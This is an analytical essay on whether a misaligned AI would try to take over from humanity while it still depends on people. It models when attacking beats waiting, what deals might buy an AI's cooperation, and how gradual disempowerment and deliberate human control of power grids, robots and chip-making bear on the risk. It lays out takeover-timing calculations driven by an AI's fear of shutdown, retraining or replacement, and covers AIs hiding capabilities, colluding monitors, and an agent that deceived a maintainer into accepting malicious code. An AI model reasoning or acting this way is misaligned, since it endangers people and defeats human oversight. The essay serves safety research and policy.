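An AI might value its survival but misjudge its chances. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that AIs and people would be especially likely to disagree about who would win a war. AI capabilities are hard to measure, the weapons would be new, and there has never been a war of this kind. An AI would have even less evidence about whether it could survive afterward, since no industrial economy has run without people.

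If there were many hostile AIs, the first to attack would probably be one of the most overconfident. Suppose that every hostile AI needs ten years to prepare, and that each makes its own estimate of this time, with a standard deviation of two years. The estimates are right on average, but the lowest one is not:

| Number of hostile AIs | Typical lowest estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years |
| 10 | 7 years |
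| 100 | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 3.5 years |

This assumes the AIs make mistakes independently. Copies of the same model would tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand copies might behave more like one or two separate AIs.

*Can the AI afford to wait?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the first AI able to attempt a takeover might be worse than people at many kinds of thinking and far better at others. Commenters disagreed about whether such an AI would time its attempt sensibly. One expected some AIs to attack too early and others to wait too long. Another replied that an AI with even a 5% chance of taking over the world would have to be thinking quite rationally. The first commenter answered that an AI could understand the world well and still reason badly about its own values and future.

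An AI could plausibly misjudge whether it would survive without people. Developers can train an AI on programming or chemistry by checking its results, but they cannot give it practice at surviving the end of humanity. An AI could therefore become expert at nearly everything needed for an attack and still do little better than guess what would happen afterward.

### Acting now or waiting

An AI could also judge its position correctly and attack anyway. Suppose that it cares only about whether it eventually succeeds, which means both defeating people and surviving without them. Let *s* be its chance of success if it acts now. If it waits *n* years, it runs a risk *h* each year that people will shut it down or a rival will overtake it. Let *w* be its chance of success if it gets through those years. Acting now is better if

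*s* > (1 − *h*)<sup>*n*</sup> × *w*

If *w* is 0.9, the AI should act now only if *s* is higher than the figure in this table:

| Yearly risk while waiting (*h*) | Waiting 3 years | Waiting 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 5% | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| 30% | 0.31 | 0.03 |

Dependence on people makes *s* small. An AI might have a 90% chance of defeating people but only a 5% chance of then keeping itself running, which gives an *s* of 0.045. If it needed ten years to become independent, it would do better to wait unless the yearly risk was above about 26%.

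It is hard to say whether any AI would face a risk that high. *Can the AI afford to wait?* lists several dangers: further training could change the AI's goals, its developers could correct them deliberately, or the company could replace the model with a newer one. The post guesses that further training is the largest danger. AI companies often replace their models within a year or two, which suggests that *h* could be far above 26% for any one model. But if the replacement had similar goals, the old model would lose much less by letting it take over.

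The AI could also attack partway through the ten years. The post suggests that it would choose the time by weighing how fast its goals were decaying against how fast its chances of success were improving. Suppose that its chance of success rises steadily from 5% now to 90% in ten years. If *h* is 10%, the best time to attack is after about nine years. If *h* is 30%, the best time is after about two years and three months, when the attack still has a 76% chance of failing. An AI whose goals were decaying quickly could therefore reason well and still launch an attack that would probably destroy it.

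Saklakov argues that if an AI would gain by attacking, rational people who knew this would try to shut it down first. Their preparations would raise *h*, which would give the AI another reason to attack sooner.

### Adding the option of a deal

People could also offer the AI something in return for cooperating. Let *b* be the value of the deal to the AI, as a fraction of the value of success, and *k* the chance that people keep their promise. The AI should then attack now only if *s* is greater than both (1 − *h*)<sup>*n*</sup> × *w* and *k* × *b*.

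How much people would have to offer depends on the AI's attitude to risk. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) considers an AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If every extra unit of resources is worth as much to it as the last, people would have to offer it more than half the universe. If it instead values *x* dollars at 1 − *e*<sup>−0.01*x*</sup>, so that each dollar is worth less than the one before, it would accept about $394, even if it thought people were only 51% likely to pay.

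The $394 is enough because, for this AI, it is already worth 98% as much as owning the universe. Take the case above where *h* is 10%, *n* is 10 years and *w* is 0.9, and suppose the AI is 90% sure that people will pay:

| Offer | Chance of success needed to justify attacking now |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.31 |
| 5% of the universe, to an AI that is neutral about risk | 0.31 |
| $394, to the risk-averse AI | 0.88 |
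| Protection that cuts the yearly risk from 10% to 1% | 0.81 |

The second offer has no effect because the AI values it at only 0.045, far less than it values waiting. Protection from shutdown works well by making waiting safer, but it gives the AI no reason to stay peaceful once it no longer needs people. The $394 would be very little to pay, but Forethought only sketches how developers might train an AI to value money in this way. It also accepts that payments would not deter an AI that was almost certain of winning.

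An AI that would break down without people is a fairly good candidate for a deal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that deals between people tend to work when neither side can be sure of winning a conflict, and such an AI could not be sure of winning a conflict with people.

At present, though, an AI has little reason to believe an offer. Researchers often deceive AIs to test them, and Alexa Pan of Redwood Research says in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that AIs will be wary of deals because developers have a strong incentive to trick them into revealing bad intentions. Transformer also describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish in which Claude 3 Opus could object to a task it disliked and direct up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. The model took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid the money.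 But offering money changed the model's behaviour no more than offering it a chance to take its objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The experiment shows that a model will respond to an offer, but gives little evidence that the money is the reason.

Law is another obstacle. Peter Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that, because today's law gives AIs no way to trade, people and AIs each do best by attacking, regardless of what the other side does. They propose letting AIs make contracts and own property so that both sides could profit from many small exchanges. This seems most useful while an AI still needs what people sell. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, points out that a party whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to honour today's terms once it is stronger. People who foresaw this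 might halt the AI's development, even if both sides would have gained from a promise the AI could be trusted to keep.

### Skill without judgement

An AI might become able to cause a catastrophe before it had the judgement to foresee how the catastrophe would affect it. AI systems in 2026 have very uneven abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of a research-level mathematics test, 99.9% on the unfamiliar puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on the hacking test ExploitBench. Yet in the research experiment that Clark reported in *Import AI 467*, the graders rejected both of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at a machine learning paper.

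Any of these models could explain that data centres need electricity and that people run the power stations, but a model might not act on that knowledge in the middle of a long task. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could hack with their usual safety filters turned off. During one run, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. According to Out-Law, it also invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code, but the maintainer spotted the problem and refused.

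The institute said it knew of no real-world harm but treated the matter as a serious security incident. An agent able to invent people to win somebody's trust could probably also have explained why the attack was harmful. If so, it had information about the consequences that did not affect what it did.

In this case, the AI would have harmed others rather than itself. An AI might ignore damage to strangers and still be careful about its own power supply, so the incident is only indirect evidence that an AI would destroy itself by mistake. But it shows that an agent can be expert at hacking and deception and still have very poor judgement about whether to use them.

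A commenter in an online discussion of Heninger's argument imagined an outcome more like a nuclear meltdown than a nuclear war. In the commenter's story, a successor to ChaosGPT plays the part of a villainous AI without thinking the plan through. It seizes a large share of the world's computers, communications and power, with terrible consequences. Later it needs maintenance and tries to phone the right people, but nobody answers and the phones no longer work, so it eventually breaks down too.

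The comparison with a meltdown is a good one, because a meltdown can do enormous damage without anybody intending it and before anybody understands what is happening. An attack can also take far fewer steps than surviving afterwards. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes, it has an 82% chance of completing 20 steps but only a 0.7% chance of completing 500. Killing everyone, however, would probably take many steps too. An AI with poor judgement is therefore more likely to cause a huge disaster and then fail than to carry out a plan for extinction.

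### How much harm a doomed AI could do

An attack that failed to achieve the AI's goals could still be a catastrophe for people. For the AI with a 90% chance of defeating people and a 5% chance of surviving without them, the chance of success is only 4.5%, but the chance that people lose and the AI then breaks down is 85.5%. The AI's dependence on people protects them only if it prevents the attack or cuts it short.

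An overconfident AI would probably do less damage than it planned, since an AI that misjudged its own survival might well misjudge the attack too. An AI that took a calculated gamble would be more capable, but sparing engineers and the people who fed them would improve its chance of surviving, so it might kill billions and leave millions alive.

An AI that had no interest in surviving would not need to spare the people who keep it running. If it could also release something that kept killing after its own power failed, such as a disease or a long-lived warming gas, it could cause mass death, and possibly extinction, without ever being able to survive without people. Malicious people might well want such an AI, since it would need working computers only until the release.

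## What AI's need for people protects, and what it does not

An AI that needs workers has a reason to keep some people alive, but no reason to leave them free. In 1860, enslaved people made up more than half the population of South Carolina and Mississippi. Planters kept them enslaved even though they could not have grown their cotton without enslaved labor.

### Ruling the people it needs

Ajeya Cotra pointed out in Planned Obsolescence that AIs could take over while they still needed people for physical work. Cotra and Lee imagined a society where workers with cameras and earpieces follow an AI's instructions. A worker there could repair a pump without understanding it, because the AI would tell them which bolt to loosen.

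If all the workers stopped on the same day, the AI would soon lose its electricity. But it would not need any particular worker, even if it needed tens of millions of them. Anyone who stopped alone would lose their income, and the AI would give the job to someone else. To organise a strike, the workers would need a way to talk without the AI overhearing, and enough food to last until it gave in.

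Mohseni uses bargaining theory to show how badly an AI could treat people it depended on. In his model, people and an AI divide the world's resources. The AI is fully productive only if people get a large enough share to keep working. People's welfare from a share *x* is

1 − *e*<sup>−*sx*</sup>

where *s* is how productive the resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had everything and *s* was 1, so their welfare was 0.63.

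Suppose AI raises *s* to 4. People would then need only 25% of the resources to be as well off as before. But if they could keep working on 10%, an AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give them little more than that, and their welfare would fall to about 0.33. They would accept this if a breakdown in relations would leave them even worse off. With these invented numbers, people would be indispensable to the AI and at peace with it, but only about half as well off as before it existed.

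People's bargaining power also shrinks as the AI needs them less. An AI that does not care about people will give them no more than their work adds. If it could produce 80% as much without them, their work adds 20% of the output, which is less than the 25% they need. Once their work adds less than they need, people could stay as well off as before only if the AI cared about them or they could seriously damage it.

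### When the AI no longer needs them

An AI that ruled its workers could have them build the machines that would replace them. Once it had enough machines, it could kill everyone without losing its power supply. Because it would not have to hurry, extinction might come decades after the takeover.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a similar change. In the model, AIs suffer occasional shared failures, and people help restore the AIs. If the AIs cannot recover without help, they cannot drive the human population to zero. As people become fewer, they restore fewer AIs, so each failure destroys more of the AI population and the harm to people eases. In one simulation, the human population fell, the AIs collapsed, people recovered, and the AIs then grew again.

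AI's need for people gives some protection against extinction, but not against huge losses of life. The protection against extinction is also weaker than it looks, because the human population in the model can recover no matter how small it gets, while a real population of a few dozen might not survive a bad winter.

The outcome is much less certain if the AIs can recover and grow by themselves. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations of this case from the same starting point, changing only when the failures happened. In 52% of them, the AIs became helpful enough within ten human generations for the human population to keep growing. In one of the others, early good luck let the AIs multiply too quickly, and the human population dwindled towards zero. The 52% is not a forecast, because the simulations used invented parameters.

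An AI that no longer needs people might also have less reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts this if the AI can get what it wants without taking anything people have. But people and machines both use land, energy and materials, and an AI could outbid people for them without violence. The economics writer Noah Smith, whom Mohseni quotes as an optimist about jobs, makes an exception for this competition over resources. If energy can be turned into more computing power, it might be profitable to let people starve.

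### Institutions that need people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their societies without any AI seizing it. Their argument is about whether governments, companies and cultures need people, rather than whether an AI does. These institutions have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to function. A government that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and officials has to keep enough of them alive, healthy and willing to cooperate. A culture that left its members unable to work or raise children would not last long.

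As AI takes over the work, institutions lose these reasons to look after people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises how Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen. People lose their jobs and then their part in economic decisions. AI produces more and more of the culture, and may learn to exploit people's weaknesses. The state becomes an efficient bureaucracy run by AI, in which citizens have little say. Each loss makes the others harder to resist, since people with less money have less of the political influence they would need to get it back. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that each transfer of a decision to AI could be reasonable on its own while the combined effect weakens people's ability to challenge any of them.

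*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, compares this future with countries whose governments are funded by oil. It argues that these governments have less incentive to look after their citizens because they do not depend on citizens' labour. The paper exaggerates when it says that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. They are fairly prosperous but have little say in how they are governed, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Norway is an exception. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and its citizens have kept control of the money.

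The loss of influence might be less gradual than the name suggests. If Lee is right that machines will do 99% of most jobs and people will do the rest, a general strike could still stop nearly everything. Workers might keep much of their power until machines could do the last 1%, and then lose it within a few years.

Kulveit and colleagues think this process could end in extinction, because people need many resources to live and would have no way to claim them.

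### Who would lose power

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks a few people gaining enormous power is more likely than everyone losing power to well-behaved AIs. Human labour might become worthless, but people would still own the companies and the machines. If AIs earned no wages, all income would go to human owners, and if they did, governments could tax those wages heavily and give the money to people. Davidson also finds it hard to see how the few dozen people running the leading states and AI companies would lose control of AIs that told them the truth. These people would know what was happening and would be few enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that everyone losing power to well-behaved AIs is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

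Defenders of the original argument reply that people can hold power officially without holding it in practice. The British government acts in the King's name, but the King does not decide what it does. This example is of limited help, because English kings did not lose their power through gradual drift alone. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him executed, and James II lost his throne to an invasion. A better reply is that ownership protects people only as far as the state is willing to enforce it. That is already true, but people who lose their savings today can usually go back to work.

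Davidson then tried to write the most convincing version of the argument he could, and it persuaded him more than he had expected. In his story, about 20 leading AI companies compete for customers. People who let slightly misaligned AIs do as they please get ahead of those who don't, and they gradually adopt beliefs that justify letting them. They come to think that if an AI wants to spend resources on something worthless, that is its own business.

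Jedlička objects that in gradual scenarios, every feedback makes things worse and society barely resists. He thinks people would notice what AI was doing to them, form movements and change its course, as they have with earlier technologies. This is a fair criticism, but strikes and protests work best against institutions that need the people taking part, so resistance would have much less effect if it began after most jobs had gone.

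Davidson's objection matters more for extinction. A few owners with obedient AIs would presumably keep themselves alive, and probably many other people too. So although gradual disempowerment is a plausible way for most people to lose their influence, it leads to extinction mainly if the AIs are also misaligned.

### Keeping people essential on purpose

If AI's dependence on people gives some protection, people could try to preserve it. Lee proposed something like this, which he called "physicalism", in Understanding AI in 2023. He would keep people in charge of the physical world. The computers that run power plants and pipelines would be disconnected from the internet, and workers would control them on site. He would also be cautious about military drones, humanoid robots and self-driving cars, perhaps giving the cars a manual override or limiting their number.

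Lee gives the example of a 2015 attack in Ukraine, in which hackers cut off electricity to about 200,000 people and utility workers restored it within a few hours by bypassing the computers. This worked because the equipment still had manual controls and the workers knew how to use them. A company that had replaced the controls and the workers with software would have had to wait until the software was working again.

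A reader of Lee's essay suggested going further and banning any robot dexterous enough to do physical work that only people can do now. Robots could still be big and strong, but they would be too clumsy to maintain themselves. Another reader preferred to allow repair robots if a person on site controlled them, with up to ten robots per operator. The first reader replied that inspectors can see whether a robot has nimble hands but can't easily detect a hidden internet connection.

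The operator rule would be fairly cheap. If an operator costs $60,000 a year and covers ten robots, the rule adds $6,000 to the yearly cost of each robot. But a company with 10,000 robots could save $54 million a year by persuading the government to allow 100 robots per operator, and its competitors would want the same change. The rule also makes people only legally necessary. If everyone died, an AI that could get around the controls would still have robots able to do the repairs. The ban would give better protection because the robots would not exist, but it would sacrifice most of their value, including their use in dangerous jobs.

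Competition between countries makes either rule harder to keep. If ten countries could build capable robots, and each independently had a 90% chance of keeping the ban for a decade, the chance that all ten kept it would be about 35% (0.9<sup>10</sup>). The true chance could be higher or lower, because countries react to what others do. A treaty with inspections might help them all keep the ban, but if one country broke it and gained cheaper factories or a larger army, the rest would be tempted to follow.

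Chip-making looks like the most promising place to keep people essential, because so few companies can do the hardest steps. A country that broke the rules could not quickly build its own version of ASML. Mohseni's model supports this choice because it implies that suppliers have bargaining power only if the AI cannot get the same thing elsewhere. If several identical groups can supply it, they undercut each other until none gains anything from being needed, unless they act together.

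But the power would belong to whoever controlled the essential step. In one of Mohseni's examples, a small group with that control stays better off than it was before AI until the AI is almost independent. The rest of humanity has to rely on the goodwill of the AI or the group much earlier.

A small group would also be easy to control or replace. An AI could bribe or threaten 500 technicians far more easily than 50 million workers, and it could learn their jobs by watching them. If the technicians wore cameras, the recordings would be the kind of examples that engineers use to train robots. A safeguard that relied on millions of people would be harder to defeat, but companies would have to pay them to do work that machines could do more cheaply.

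Some proposals aim for more permanent dependence. In an online discussion, one commenter suggested designing AI so that it could never be sure it would survive without human help, for example by leaving people in sole control of something it could not copy. Nobody has shown how to build this for an AI cleverer than its designers, and such an AI would have a strong reason to control the people it needed. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) proposes a more modest arrangement, "conditional mutualism under governance", in which people and AI depend on each other, but it does not assume that cooperation would be stable without rules to support it.

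### Using the delay

Even ten more years of dependence could be valuable. Suppose researchers have a 5% chance each year of learning how to check reliably whether an AI's goals are safe. They would have a 40% chance of succeeding within ten years, by which point Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient, and a 92% chance within 50 years, which is Lee's median. The deadline could be earlier, because an AI that took over while it still needed people could stop the research.

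Mohseni, like Cotra, also wants people to use the time to track how far AI still depends on them. He suggests that governments preserve ways to penalize a hostile AI, which would be people's only remaining leverage once it was independent. While people can still halt AI development, governments could also build mechanisms that bind AI to future terms. He warns against halting an AI merely because it is very capable, since every capable AI, friendly or hostile, would then have a reason to hide its abilities.

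He also advises against relying on AIs to police each other. In his model, misaligned AIs spread because they keep resources that aligned AIs leave to people. Suppose aligned AIs leave people 20% of their resources, and aligned monitors catch a misaligned AI 80% of the time and take away half of what it has. The expected penalty is 40%, enough for misaligned AIs to die out while they are rare. But if the monitors come from the same population and the misaligned ones catch nobody, the penalty falls as misalignment spreads. Once more than half the AIs are misaligned, they take over.

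Other measures depend on people having influence over governments as well as over AI. *Position* argues for taxing AI before governments lose their incentive to serve citizens, and Norway's experience with oil suggests that this order matters.

Lo and Zhao also want people to act while AI still depends on them, but they find that strict control can backfire. If people judge AIs imperfectly and punish failure too harshly, the AIs that spread may be those best at appearing helpful or escaping control. Even real alignment can fade after the restrictions end, unless helping people still benefits the AIs that do it.
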